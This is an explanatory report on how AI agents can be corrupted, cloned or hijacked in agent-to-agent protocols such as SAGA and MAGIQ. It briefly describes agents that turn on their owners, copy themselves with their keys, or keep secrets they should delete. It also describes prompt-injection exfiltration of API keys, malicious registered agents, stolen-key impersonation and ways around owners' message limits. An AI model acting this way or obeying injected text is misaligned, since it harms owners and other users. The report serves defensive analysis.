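# Corruption and replication of AI agents: what an adversary gains from stealing an agent's keys and internal state

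## AI agents, their keys and the attacker model

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that acts for an owner, the person or organisation that registers the agent and is responsible for it. Agents make plans, keep notes in memory, operate tools such as a mail client and, increasingly, exchange messages with other people's agents. They use secret keys to prove their identity on a network. In cryptography, an adversary corrupts an agent by obtaining its secret keys and internal state and controlling what it sends from then on. The internal state is everything else the agent holds at the moment of corruption, such as its memory, prompts, counters and the keys of open sessions. Replication means running more copies of the agent, called clones, with the same keys, state and identity.

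Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, lists interactions between agents that are already emerging, such as trading agents negotiating on market platforms and personal assistants scheduling appointments for their owners. He argues that securing each agent in isolation does not secure the network they form. An attacker who steals an agent's tokens or service credentials can exercise its authority over every connected service, according to the threat taxonomy in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026). An agent's state can also leak, as shown by EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that became public in June 2025. A malicious email could extract sensitive data from Copilot's context window, the text the model was working from, without any action by the user (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026, *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed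 Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries*).

The common protocols do little about this. Google's Agent2Agent (A2A) connects agents to one another, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects them to tools. Laws and colleagues write that neither has built-in security, which is a little too strong because MCP relies on OAuth, an established standard for granting access (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*). Avizheh, Mallick and colleagues (2026) make a narrower, more defensible criticism in *MAGIQ* that neither protocol enforces an owner's rules about who may contact whom. In their concept paper for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth and colleagues treat even basic questions as open, including how to issue, update and revoke agents' keys. They leave agents from untrusted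 outside sources for a later round of the project.

### Alice, Bob and the Provider

*SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system for governing agents, gives the example of Alice's calendar agent, which contacts Bob's calendar agent to find a meeting time and then uses an email tool to send the confirmations. A slightly larger example includes every role in this setting. Alice owns a calendar agent, and Bob owns an email agent. Their team leader, Carol, owns an orchestrator, an agent that receives a task, divides it and assigns the parts to other agents. When Carol tells the orchestrator to arrange Thursday's budget review, it requests Alice's free hours from the calendar agent and has the email agent send the invitations. The calendar and email agents can also message each other directly, for instance when Alice has to move the meeting.

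Agents find one another through the Provider, a registry that lists agents and decides which may contact which. Alice first opens an account with the Provider and proves through an outside identity service that she is a real person. She then names her agent (alice@company.com:calendar_agent), generates its keys, signs the public keys together with the agent's network address, and sends this signed record to the Provider. The agent keeps the secret keys on her device. Alice also writes a contact policy, which sets who may open contact with her agent and how often.

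To reach the calendar agent, the orchestrator sends both agents' names to the Provider, which checks them against the policy and returns the calendar agent's signed contact details. The two agents then communicate directly, within limits set by access tokens in SAGA and by message budgets in MAGIQ. Halfway through the task, Alice's agent holds several things worth stealing: its secret keys, Alice's free hours, its conversation with the orchestrator so far, and the number of messages it may still send.

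### Keys, signatures and channels

Public-key cryptography gives each party two matching keys, a public key that anyone may know and a secret key that only its holder has. The holder uses the secret key to compute a digital signature on a message, and anyone with the public key can check it. SAGA and MAGIQ both require signatures that an attacker cannot forge on a new message, even after obtaining signatures on messages of the attacker's choice. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular name. A certificate authority, which all sides trust, signs Alice's certificate, and Alice signs her calendar agent's keys. Bob's agent can therefore trace the signatures from the calendar agent to Alice, and from Alice to the authority.

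A hash function turns an input of any length into a string of fixed length, 256 bits for SHA-256. Nobody should be able to find an input that matches a given output, or two inputs with the same output. Combined with a shared key, a hash function also yields a message authentication code. The sender computes a short tag from the key and the message, and the receiver recomputes the tag and compares. HMAC, the code that MAGIQ uses, hashes twice, roughly H(k₁, H(k₂, m)), where m is the message and k₁ and k₂ are two variants of the shared key. The tag takes little computation, but because either key holder could have made it, it can't prove to anyone else who sent the message, as a signature can.

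Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that protects ordinary web traffic, combines these parts into a secure channel. In an opening handshake, one program checks the other's certificate, or both do in mutual TLS, and they agree on fresh keys. They then encrypt every message and can detect tampering. SAGA and MAGIQ both run over mutual TLS. However, TLS protects each connection separately. If Bob's email agent passes a request from the orchestrator to a third agent, that agent can use TLS to verify only that the message came from Bob's agent. *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds signed envelopes, which preserve a message's integrity over several hops.

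A long-term key identifies an agent until its owner replaces the key or withdraws the agent. A session key serves one conversation. In MAGIQ, each agent has two long-term key pairs, one for TLS and one for its identity. For each session, the two agents each contribute a random value, r₁ and r₂, and compute the key k = H(r₁, r₂).

SAGA derives its shared keys with the Diffie–Hellman exchange. One party keeps a secret number x and publishes gˣ mod p, where p is a large prime and g a fixed number; the other keeps y and publishes gʸ mod p. Each can then compute gˣʸ mod p, but an eavesdropper who sees only the published values cannot feasibly do so. One secret is the long-term access key of the agent that opens contact, and the other is the secret part of a one-time key that the receiving agent's owner generated in advance. The resulting shared key encrypts the access token.

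### Five security goals

Avizheh and colleagues list five properties that MAGIQ should provide. For the orchestrator and Alice's calendar agent they come to this:

- Confidentiality: only these two agents can read the messages they exchange.
- Authentication: each agent can verify the other's identity, both when the TLS connection opens and in the agents' own messages.
- Integrity: nobody can alter, forge, replay or reorder the messages undetected.
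- Attribution, which Avizheh and colleagues call accountability: anyone can verify which agent sent a message and which owner stands behind that agent.
- Authorisation: no agent deals with another without its owner's permission, or beyond the number of sessions, the time and the number of messages that the owner allows.

Attribution is probably the least familiar of these. Avizheh and colleagues describe a malicious agent that asks a benign one to carry out a step in writing attack code. The benign agent's owner then needs evidence that will convince outsiders of where the request came from, and a protected channel between the two agents does not provide it.

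All five properties concern who may send what to whom, so an agent can satisfy them all and still do something foolish, such as following a prompt injection (text crafted so that a language model takes it for an instruction). Syros, Suri and colleagues (2026) list defence against prompt injection as a non-goal in the slides for their conference talk on SAGA.

### Whom SAGA and MAGIQ trust

Syros and colleagues at Northeastern University published SAGA in 2025 and presented it at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium in 2026. They designed it to give owners control of their agents from registration to shutdown, and to limit the harm a malicious agent can do to others. They assume that the certificate authority and the outside identity service can be trusted. They also assume that the Provider is honest but curious, meaning that its operator runs the protocol as written but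 may study the metadata and traffic that pass through it.

The slides and the paper agree less about owners. The slides assume that owners trust each other, while Syros and colleagues allow in the paper that an adversary may register malicious agents, though only under the adversary's own identity. The paper also assumes that the adversary doesn't obtain secret keys, which seems to conflict with a threat model that includes compromised agents and shared keys. The assumption is consistent with that threat model only if it covers just the keys of honest agents, those that follow the protocol and that no adversary controls.

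MAGIQ followed in 2026, from a team at the University of Calgary and Northeastern that includes two of SAGA's authors, Cristina Nita-Rotaru and Alina Oprea. It aims to replace cryptography, including Diffie–Hellman, that a quantum computer could break and that draft NIST guidance would retire by 2035. It also aims to let owners set finer limits, for a single session or for a whole task that an orchestrator spreads over several agents. Avizheh and colleagues fully trust the certificate authority and the owners, and treat the Provider as honest but curious, as in SAGA. They also assume an accurate shared clock and trusted hardware that protects owners' signing software.

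That last assumption may matter more than its brief mention suggests. In the MAGIQ experiments, the owner and the owner's agents share a device. This hardware would therefore have to keep Alice's own signing key from an intruder who had taken over her agent, though this is an inference from the set-up and not a claim of the paper.

Laws and colleagues examined what happens when the Provider can't be trusted. A compromised Provider could admit owners without checking that they are human, hand out extra one-time keys, or discard Alice's request to revoke her agent. Their strongest remedy runs the Provider as a group of replicas and requires a quorum of honest ones for every operation. This cut throughput to roughly 1% of SAGA's on the most common class of request. Monitoring kept about 95% and auditing about 85%, but both detect a dishonest Provider only after it has begun to misbehave. MAGIQ's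 attacker model keeps the assumption that the Provider is trustworthy, so the adversary can take over agents and the network but not the Provider.

### MAGIQ's attacker model, clause by clause

In MAGIQ, the adversary has a quantum computer and tries to break the system's guarantees, while everyone else uses ordinary computers. Avizheh and colleagues give it full control of the network, so it can eavesdrop on, intercept, replay, delay, drop and inject messages except where the cryptography prevents this. Encryption hides messages and authentication tags expose forgeries, but they can't guarantee delivery, and the paper places denial-of-service attacks on the network out of scope. An adversary that also holds an agent's keys might be able to read traffic it recorded earlier, or delay Alice's warning that her agent has been compromised.

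The adversary is also "monolithic", meaning that it coordinates all corrupted agents, which may share their secret keys and internal states. Suppose it controls both Alice's calendar agent and Carol's orchestrator. It then controls both ends of their conversation, and no honest agent is left in the session to refuse a message. The remaining questions are which of the owners' limits still apply and what two corrupted agents can do together that neither could do alone.

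Corruption is static, meaning the adversary chooses all its victims before the protocol starts. Avizheh and colleagues describe this as a common simplification in security proofs of this kind. The model therefore doesn't cover Bob's email agent, which is honest on Monday and hacked mid-session on Wednesday. Their wording is also somewhat ambiguous about when corruption happens. One passage places it before the protocol runs and another before the agent communicates with other agents, and in MAGIQ registration comes between the two. How much does the exact moment matter, and do any of the guarantees still hold after Wednesday's theft?

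In this attacker model, an adversary who corrupts an agent obtains its secret keys and internal state at the same time. A real theft may yield only one of them. A thief might copy a key file from a backup without seeing the agent's memory, or read the agent's context, as in EchoLeak, without obtaining a key. The model does not specify what either is worth without the other.

Corrupted agents "may thereafter deviate arbitrarily from the protocol", which computer scientists also call Byzantine behaviour. Once corrupted, Alice's agent may send anything or nothing, and may misreport its own counters. A rule that only the agent itself applies no longer restrains it, so each limit Alice set holds only if the Provider or the agent at the other end also checks it.

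Finally, the adversary may clone a corrupted agent, on the same device or on others, and the clones may share the original's keys and state. Syros and colleagues had already considered an agent that copies itself and passes its keys and access tokens to an unregistered child. Avizheh and colleagues add that Sybil attacks, in which one party runs several identities that look independent, become possible "if such replicas can appear as distinct identities". This depends on what it takes to obtain a new identity from the Provider. Even if clones cannot obtain new identities, ten copies of the calendar agent running under Alice's name may each get the original's message allowance, or they may have to share it.

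## What counts as corrupting an agent

MAGIQ applies the idea of corruption to AI agents, which cryptographers have used for decades in secure multi-party computation. That field studies how people who distrust each other can compute a joint result, such as the total of their votes, without revealing their own inputs. *Security and Composition of Multiparty Cryptographic Protocols* (Canetti, 2000) defines what happens when an adversary corrupts a party. The adversary learns the party's input, its random input, and every message it has sent or received. From then on, the adversary also sees every message the party receives, and an active adversary chooses what the party sends.

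The random input is the random bits a program uses to make its keys and one-off values. A program's code, inputs, random bits and incoming messages determine everything it does, so an adversary who has them all can recompute anything the program computed. For Alice's calendar agent, that includes the random value r₁ that it contributed to a session key. If the agent's language model runs on Alice's own device and picks words at random, the seed for those choices is also part of the random input, although this extension to language models is this report's analysis and not part of Canetti's definition.

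In Canetti's model, an adversary who corrupts a party sees its state from every protocol run the party has taken part in, finished or not. Someone who breaks into the calendar agent during its session with Carol's orchestrator therefore also gets the agent's state from its session with Bob's email agent.

Cryptographers still use much the same definition. In *zk-DEAP*, a protocol for adding up private inputs without a trusted party (Ramanan, Haldeman and Apthorpe, 2026), an adversary who corrupts a participant learns its entire internal state, including its secrets and the history of its randomness. Corrupted participants may coordinate and deviate from the protocol in any way. The protocol assumes that the adversary can't corrupt enough participants to decrypt the total.

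### From eavesdropping to arbitrary deviation

*Universally Composable Security* (Canetti, 2001) describes several grades of corruption. In the mildest, which Canetti calls leakage, the adversary obtains only some function of a party's state. EchoLeak, the flaw that exposed data from Copilot's context, seems to be an example.

In passive corruption, the adversary reads the party's whole internal state, but the party still follows the protocol. This grade often represents attacks that come after the protocol has finished, such as someone reading an agent's stored logs. In one version, the adversary also decides after each step whether to let the next message go out or silence the party for good. An ordinary crash, as when Alice's laptop battery dies, looks the same to the other agents as this silencing, but it isn't corruption because nobody learns anything from it.

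Under Byzantine corruption, the party hands its entire state to the adversary and its own program becomes inactive. The adversary then writes every message the party sends. For an AI agent, this means that the language model no longer determines what the agent sends. The adversary may keep using the model, alter it, or replace it with a ten-line script. A corrupted party can also lie about its inputs, and Canetti notes that protocols can't in general prevent this. If Alice's corrupted agent reports that she is free at three on Thursday, its signature proves that the report came from the agent but not that she is free.

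A party may also recover and stop obeying the adversary, in which case Canetti calls the corruption mobile or transient.

### What erasing old data changes

How much of a party's history the adversary gets depends on whether the party can reliably delete it. Suppose the calendar agent deletes each session key when the session ends. If the deletion works, an adversary who breaks in on Wednesday won't find Monday's key. Canetti represents this by giving the adversary only the party's current state. If deletion is unreliable, the adversary gets all the past states as well, and Canetti uses this harsher version for his own definitions. In the 2001 framework, he represents it with programs that can write to each memory cell only once, so nothing is ever erased.

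Canetti is cautious about relying on erasure partly because systems make backups independently of the protocol, and people can often recover deleted data from magnetic disks. He is more concerned that no outside observer can verify an erasure. *Adaptively Secure Multi-party Computation* (Canetti, Feige and colleagues, 1996) had already linked how much an adversary learns by corrupting a party to how far one trusts honest parties to carry out instructions that nobody else can check. Canetti argues that trusting erasure is more reasonable when a single administrator controls all the machines.

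Alice's and Bob's agents have no common administrator, so Bob shouldn't depend on Alice's agent to delete the keys to their conversations. Erasure is probably even harder for AI agents, because they keep notes and transcripts to do their jobs, and the company that hosts the language model may keep further copies. Deleting a session key does little to protect a conversation that is still in the agent's notes.

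### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Other agents see only the messages they receive, so different failures of an agent can look alike to them. Asking who holds the agent's keys and who chooses its messages helps tell these failures apart.

| Case | Who holds the keys | Who chooses the messages |
|---|---|---|
| Passive corruption | The owner and the adversary | The agent |
| Byzantine corruption | The adversary, perhaps alongside the owner | The adversary |
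| Prompt injection | The owner | The agent, steered by the adversary's text |
| Malicious participant | The adversary, as the agent's own owner | The adversary |
| Agent that turns on its owner | The owner | The agent, against the owner's wishes |
| Honest mistake | The owner | The agent, wrongly |

Prompt injection is probably the easiest attack to confuse with corruption. Suppose a stranger hides an instruction in a meeting invitation, and Alice's calendar agent obeys it by sending out her schedule. The outgoing message carries a valid signature, but the agent made it on Alice's device and the stranger never saw the key.

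Security researchers call a program in this position a confused deputy, after a story in Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. According to the lecture slides *Confused Deputy*, the compiler also had permission to write to the system's billing file, which ordinary users did not. When a user named the billing file for this output, the operating system checked the compiler's permissions and allowed the write, so the compiler overwrote the file. The compiler had authority from both the user and the administrator, and it used the administrator's authority to carry out the user's request.

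*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes an order of authority for AI agents in which the developer comes first, followed by the operator, the user and the environment, which includes web pages and tool output. Most agents give text from the environment much more authority than this order does. Chu calls the error principal trust inversion and traces indirect prompt injection to it.

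Prompt injection is closer to what Canetti's framework calls coercion than to Byzantine corruption. A coercer tries to influence what a party contributes without physically controlling the party at the time, as when someone pressures a voter. An injector also works by influence, but unlike a coerced voter, who knows about the pressure, an injected agent may mistake the instruction for a legitimate one. An injector has less control than a thief because the attack depends on the model following the instruction. The ordinary code that signs and counts messages may also keep working correctly, unless the agent has permission to change it.

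However, an injection can lead to theft. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to summarise a web page whose hidden description told it to "verify connectivity" by sending the user's API key, a password for a software service, to the attacker's server. The attacker controlled the web page but had no access to the agent's system. Over 480 runs, the agent sent out sensitive data about 89% of the time, and checks on its final answer missed 95% of the successful attacks.

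The rate may not carry over to stronger agents, because Lan and colleagues used a small model with 7 billion parameters and put the sensitive data directly in its context. Theft by injection is a more general risk, since an injection might extract any secret the model can read. An agent's identity keys are safer if only the code around the model can use them. Once an attacker has those keys, clearing the malicious text from the agent's context no longer ends the attack.

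### What a malicious participant can do without stealing anything

An adversary that can register its own agent doesn't need to trick or rob anyone. In a security proof, such an agent counts as corrupted from the start, since the adversary knows its keys and chooses its messages. Canetti writes that under static corruption the adversary is an "imaginary concept" that represents a collection of dishonest parties. The difference between a malicious owner and a thief matters a good deal in practice, because the owner can use only the names and permissions of the agents it registered, while the thief can use Alice's.

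*Agent-Canary-Mas* (Liu, Gai and colleagues, 2026) measures what a malicious participant can achieve. The attacker runs one properly registered agent or service and may change only what its role normally allows it to publish or return. The study excludes stolen and forged credentials, collusion, and direct tampering with other agents.

The experiment used 975 pairs of tasks in healthcare, finance, logistics, research and travel. Each pair had a benign and a malicious version with the same goal, roles, tools and starting data, but in the malicious version the attacker changed one property it controlled. A third of the pairs ran on A2A, a third on the Agent Network Protocol (ANP), which uses decentralised identities, and a third on the Bot Coordination Service (BCS), in which a central coordinator routes messages. Running both versions of each pair with three language models gave 5,850 runs.

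In one finance task, a coordinator must check whether a batch of payments is approved, and a payment operator then either holds the batch or prepares it for submission. The attacker rewrites the description of its own service so that the coordinator chooses it as the source of the approval status. Liu and colleagues count that choice as a local success. They count harm separately, for example if the operator relies on a false status and changes its decision.

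The table shows averages over five classes of attack, with the range across the three models.

| Protocol | Attacks that succeeded locally | Local successes that led to harm |
|---|---|---|
| A2A | 97.6–99.9% | 82.8–85.5% |
| ANP | 87.3–91.6% | 62.8–81.4% |
| BCS | 72.2–90.5% | 82.0–97.0% |

Results varied widely around these averages, depending on the attack. On ANP, attacks that gave returned content more authority than it deserved succeeded locally in at least 89% of cases, but no more than 19% of those successes led to harm. Later agents often reinterpreted the content or required evidence before acting on it. On ANP and BCS, attacks that sent work to the wrong recipient succeeded less often, in 48–67% of cases, but at least 92% of those successes led to harm. Later checks rarely corrected the routing.

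Liu and colleagues also tested a defence, called the Guard, on the finance tasks with one of the models. It checks whether a message or description has the authority to be used as the agent is about to use it. Local success fell from 86.1% to 53.8%, and the share of successes that led to harm fell from 65.5% to 31.2%. Multiplying these averages gives a rough estimate of overall harm, which fell from about 56% of tasks to 17%. The Guard also interrupted some legitimate work, and the completion rate fell from about 99.8% to 95.1%.

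The experiments used simulated records and payments, and the model that ran the agents also judged some of the outcomes, so its errors may have affected both the agents' behavior and the judgments. With those limits in mind, the results suggest a minimum for the harm that corruption could do in the same tasks, because a thief who took over the attacker's agent could send all the same messages and also do things that Liu and colleagues excluded, such as combining several stolen agents.

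They also asked a model to identify the agent responsible for each harmful outcome and scored it with F1, a measure that penalises both missed culprits and false accusations. The model scored 29.7% with the protocols' own logs and 95.5% with records that connected each message to the agent that used it and to what happened next. Such detailed records would also be valuable to a thief, so an owner who wants reliable attribution may have to keep data that it would be safer to erase.

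### Agents that go wrong without an attacker

An agent can also act against its owner without an outsider's involvement. Canetti writes that parties may become corrupted "on their own accord", though he considers an external break-in more realistic. A proof can therefore treat the agent's own program as the adversary. Doing so probably overstates the danger from a single misbehaving agent, because MAGIQ's adversary pools the secrets of all corrupted agents, while an agent that goes wrong by itself has only its own secrets.

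An honest mistake, such as sending Thursday's invitation to the wrong Bob, involves no adversary or bad intent. A limit that holds no matter what an agent sends also holds when the agent makes a mistake, so the other agents don't need to work out why a message is wrong.

Security proofs usually assume that honest parties follow the protocol in every detail, including how they draw random numbers. *Secure computation with honest-looking parties* (Canetti and Ostrovsky, 1999) studies parties that only appear to do so. According to Canetti, proving security is much harder when every party may deviate undetectably, and in some settings it is impossible. An AI agent that keeps a copy of a key it should have deleted would be an honest-looking party in this sense, even if nobody has attacked it.

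### Three hard cases

Suppose Alice keeps her agent's keys in a hardware module, a chip that signs messages but never releases the keys. A prompt injection could make the agent request signatures on the attacker's messages, but the attacker couldn't copy the keys. This falls short of corruption as Canetti defines it. During the injection, however, Bob's agent may be unable to distinguish it from corruption, because it receives correctly signed messages that the attacker chose. When Alice clears the malicious text, the attacker can no longer obtain new signatures but keeps those it has collected, which may remain usable unless each signed message expires or answers a fresh challenge from the recipient. It seems reasonable to treat the agent as corrupted during the injection and honest afterwards, while allowing for the signatures already in circulation.

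A thief might instead copy the agent's keys from a backup without obtaining its language model, prompts or memory. The thief can still impersonate the agent by writing messages by hand or using another model, because a signature doesn't depend on which program composed the message. In Byzantine corruption, too, the adversary doesn't need to keep running the party's own program. The missing memory matters more, because the thief may be unable to continue an open conversation. This case is partial corruption because the thief can speak for the agent without knowing everything the agent knows. Someone who steals only the model and prompts can imitate the agent convincingly but can't prove the imitation is the agent.

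The third thief copies everything and leaves the original agent running. If the thief only reads the copy, the theft resembles passive corruption, except that Canetti's adversary continues to see whatever the party receives, while a single copy shows only what the agent held when it was copied. If Alice changes her plans the next day, the thief can find out only with continuing access or a way to decrypt the agent's traffic.

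Once the thief starts sending messages, two programs send messages under one identity. From Bob's point of view, this is a case of arbitrary deviation, because an adversary can follow the protocol most of the time and depart from it when that is useful. Alice, however, still has a working agent and may notice nothing. In *Automatically Detecting the Misuse of Secrets*, Milner, Cremers and colleagues include clones in their threat model and design protocols that detect when somebody has misused a key, but such protocols can't detect a thief who never uses the stolen key.

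### Why assume arbitrary deviation

Bob's agent can check the signatures, times and number of messages from Alice's agent, but it can't inspect the reasoning behind them. If it asked for an account of that reasoning, a corrupted agent could invent one. As in Canetti's argument about erasure, Bob's security shouldn't depend on something inside Alice's device that he can't verify, so any guarantee he receives should hold whatever her agent sends. Chu similarly argues that a defence is unsound if it assumes the honesty of any of six kinds of actor: developers, operators, users, peer agents, software suppliers and the environment.

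With a guarantee of this kind, it is also unnecessary to diagnose the cause of a failure. If Bob's agent accepts at most ten messages from Alice's agent, whatever their content, the limit applies equally to a thief, an injected agent and a malfunctioning one. Protection that relies on a model's judgement is less stable, because an owner could weaken it just by switching models. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, the average share of local successes that led to harm was 76% with GPT-5.6 Terra and 88% with GLM-5.2.

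Treating every agent that reads hostile text as fully corrupted may be too pessimistic when the attacker can only influence the model's behavior. An injected agent may refuse some requests, and it may have no way to reveal its keys or falsify its counters. In ANP's content attacks, this resistance contained more than 80% of the local successes. Cryptographers have also developed less extreme assumptions. The book chapter *Definitions* covers covert adversaries, which are willing to cheat but want to avoid being caught, alongside passive and fully malicious ones.

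The objection holds for forecasts, because arbitrary deviation describes the worst an agent could do, and measured rates are a better guide to how often harm will occur. It is a weaker reason to relax a guarantee, because an attacker can reword an injection and try again, and Lan and colleagues reached 89% with deliberately simple instructions. An injection may also extract a credential, after which the model's resistance no longer matters. The covert model is of limited help too, because Alice may take the blame for what an attacker does through her agent.

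Even so, a protocol that withstands arbitrary deviation does little against a false statement that follows its rules. A registered service with no right to approve anything may still send the payment operator a correctly signed approval within its message limit. To stop this, the operator has to check whether the sender has authority over the payment, as the Guard does.

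## What stolen keys give and what stolen state adds

The keys and pieces of state a thief might take from an agent differ greatly in value. A TLS key stolen on Wednesday doesn't help the thief read Monday's encrypted messages, but a stolen memory file may contain a summary of them.

In SAGA, Alice's calendar agent stores a TLS key, a long-term access-control key and the secret halves of its one-time keys. In MAGIQ, it stores a TLS key and an identity key for signatures. The table assumes that a thief has only one of these items and has recorded the agent's encrypted traffic. Most of the entries are inferences from how the protocols work, not results reported in the SAGA and MAGIQ papers.

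| Stolen item | Past messages | Open conversations | Future messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLS key | Stay closed | Stay closed to a listener | The thief can open connections as the agent |
| Signing key (MAGIQ) | Stay closed, though the thief can sign backdated ones | No direct effect | The thief can sign as the agent, but needs more to open a session |
| Access-control key (SAGA) | Stay closed | Stay closed | Useful mainly with the TLS key |
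| Stored one-time keys (SAGA) | Stay closed | Stay closed | May let an unwelcome agent reach the victim |
| Live TLS session keys | Open back to the last change of key | The thief can read and alter them | Nothing once the connection ends |
| Session key (MAGIQ) | Stay closed | The thief can forge tags but not read | Nothing in a new session |
| Access token | Nothing | Depends on whether the token is tied to a key | Nothing after it expires |
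| Counters and seeds | Show how many messages the agent sent | A seed yields the remaining message allowance | Nothing in a new session |
| Memory files | Whatever the agent wrote down | Plans and background | Clues to behaviour, or control if the thief can edit them |
| System prompt and context | The conversation so far | A snapshot | Help in writing an injection |
| Model weights | Usually nothing | Nothing | Imitation and rehearsal |

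### Why old sessions stay closed

In older versions of TLS, one program could choose a session secret and encrypt it with the other's long-term public key. Anyone who recorded the traffic and later stole the matching secret key could decrypt the whole session. In current TLS, the two programs agree on session keys using temporary values generated for that connection, and use their long-term keys only to sign the exchange. Once both have deleted the temporary values, a thief can't use the long-term keys to recover the session keys. Cryptographers call this property forward secrecy.

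The MAGIQ experiments use X25519 (a form of Diffie–Hellman) and ML-KEM-768 to establish the connection's keys, and ML-DSA-65 to sign. A thief who copies the ML-DSA key from Alice's laptop can impersonate her agent from then on, but can't use that key to decrypt recordings of earlier connections.

MAGIQ's agents also send each other r₁ and r₂, the values from which they derive their own session key k, inside the TLS connection, so anyone who could decrypt that connection could also compute k. Avizheh and colleagues write that stealing long-term credentials does not compromise earlier session keys, a property called forward secrecy, but they leave modelling and proving it to future work. Their existing theorem doesn't cover it because the theorem assumes static corruption, whereas forward secrecy concerns a theft after an honest session has ended.

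The claim seems sound if TLS has forward secrecy and the agents delete r₁, r₂ and k when they finish. The protocol requires agents to delete the values for counting messages as they use them, but its steps don't include deleting r₁, r₂ or k.

### Posing as other agents to the victim

A thief with the calendar agent's key can pose as that agent to Bob. In some protocols, the thief can also pose as Bob's agent to Alice's. Blake-Wilson, Johnson and Menezes (1997) call this second attack key-compromise impersonation in *Key Agreement Protocols and Their Security Analysis*.

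Suppose Alice's and Bob's agents have long-term secrets *a* and *b*, respectively, and derive their shared key from gᵃᵇ. Bob's agent computes the key from *b* and Alice's public value gᵃ. A thief who has stolen *a* can compute the same key from *a* and Bob's public value gᵇ. If knowing this key is the only proof of identity, Alice's agent will accept the thief as Bob's agent, send the thief Alice's free hours and believe a false report of Bob's.

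Mutual TLS prevents this by requiring Bob's agent to sign the current handshake, which a thief can't do with Alice's key. For the same reason, the thief can't use the key to relay messages between the two agents unnoticed, because Alice's agent would reject the thief's connection even though Bob's would accept it.

Without TLS, SAGA's token exchange appears to have this weakness. A thief who steals the orchestrator's access-control key and learns the calendar agent's public one-time key can compute the key that encrypts the token and make a token that seems to come from the calendar agent. With TLS, the orchestrator would still reject the thief, because it checks the calendar agent's TLS certificate before requesting a token. SAGA does not describe this attack, which is an inference from its protocol, but it suggests that replacing mutual TLS with something weaker would also weaken the token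 exchange.

### SAGA's access-control and one-time keys

A thief with both the TLS key and the access-control key can act as the orchestrator. The thief can ask the Provider for a one-time key, connect to the calendar agent and decrypt the token it returns. The thief also needs the Provider's signed confirmation that the orchestrator is registered, but this isn't secret, because the orchestrator sends a copy to each agent it requests a token from.

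An adversary who steals only the access-control key gains little. The key can decrypt old tokens, but the adversary must also see inside the TLS connections that carried them. A token contains a random number, its issue and expiry times, a request limit and a public key, so an expired one reveals almost nothing. TLS encrypts the conversation itself.

Stolen one-time keys may let a thief get around Alice's contact policy. The Provider enforces that policy by deciding which agents receive her agent's one-time keys. A thief who has the secret halves can compute the public halves and give one to a registered agent that Alice has blocked. That agent could present the key directly to the calendar agent. In the steps that Syros and colleagues set out, the calendar agent checks the other agent's registration and whether the one-time key is valid, but doesn't check the contact policy, so it would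 probably issue a token.

Syros and colleagues tested an agent that the contact policy excluded, but that agent asked the Provider for a key and the Provider refused. They did not test stolen keys, so it is an inference that such keys would get around the policy. The receiving agent could block this route fairly easily by keeping its own copy of the policy.

### MAGIQ's signing key and the owner's approval

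In MAGIQ, an agent uses its identity key to sign the message that opens a session. A thief with this key can produce messages that outsiders will attribute to that agent. The thief can also backdate them, because a signature alone doesn't prove when it was made.

To open a session, however, the agent needs its own keys, the Provider's signed permission and, for each session, Alice's signature on its message allowance. A thief who copies both of the agent's keys to another computer still has to get Alice's signature. If the thief controls the agent on Alice's laptop, her signing software may approve the request as routine, since it comes from the usual place and fits her policy. So an intruder on the laptop may do more than someone with the same keys elsewhere.

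The exception is an orchestrator that doesn't know in advance which agents it will contact. So that it doesn't have to ask Carol for a signature each time, MAGIQ lets her give it a batch of m single-use signing keys. Each key authorises up to n messages to one agent, so the batch authorises up to m × n. With five keys and a limit of ten messages each, a thief who steals the unused batch could authorise 50 messages without contacting Carol's software for approval, though the Provider would still have to permit each contact.

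### Taking over an open conversation

TLS session keys encrypt the messages in an open MAGIQ conversation, and a separate session key, k, produces their authentication tags. A thief who steals only k can compute a valid tag for a false message but can't read the conversation or insert the message into the encrypted connection. A thief who has the TLS session keys and controls the network can read and insert messages until the connection closes. Some TLS software also stores a secret for resuming connections quickly, and a thief who copies it may be able to reconnect as the agent without its long-term TLS key.

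A MAGIQ session can continue over several TLS connections. A thief with the long-term TLS key, the unspent message allowance and k can open a new connection and continue the conversation. This seems to require neither the agent's identity key nor a new signature from Alice, who approved the allowance when the session began. A thief with both long-term keys but no session data has to start a new session and get Alice's approval. During a session, the internal state can therefore be more useful than the identity key.

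MAGIQ records the allowance as a chain of hashes. The agent repeatedly hashes a secret seed, commits to the final value, and then reveals one earlier value with each message. An adversary who steals the next unused value can send one message, while one who steals the seed can compute all the remaining values. The adversary gains nothing against an honest partner by stealing or changing the agent's counter, because the partner keeps its own count.

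MAGIQ's published formula may not keep the seed secret from the other agent. The formula takes the session identifier, the two agents' names and a chain number, and the other agent recomputes the seed when the allowance runs out. But if that agent can recompute the seed at the end, it could presumably do so at the start and learn the whole chain, as could a thief who took over the agent. To prevent this, the calculation would have to include a secret that the other agent doesn't have until the end, and the published formula doesn't show one.

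### Bearer tokens and bound tokens

A bearer token works for whoever presents it, like a train ticket with no name on it. Many services issue OAuth access tokens of this kind. A bound token works only if the presenter can also prove they hold a particular key.

SAGA binds each token to the agent it is issued to. When the calendar agent issues a token to the orchestrator, it includes the orchestrator's public access-control key in the token. If a thief steals the token and presents it from another registered agent, TLS identifies that agent, and the calendar agent closes the connection because that agent's key differs from the one in the token. If the thief has also stolen the orchestrator's keys, the TLS certificate matches the token and the calendar agent accepts the request, because it cannot distinguish the thief from the orchestrator.

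Syros and colleagues implemented both cases among their eight attacks. The receiving agent rejected the stolen token when the wrong agent presented it. It accepted a valid token from the agent it belonged to, until the token expired or reached its request limit. They reason that an agent given another agent's keys and tokens gains only that agent's capabilities. This limits what an adversary gains, but it doesn't protect Alice if the stolen capabilities are hers.

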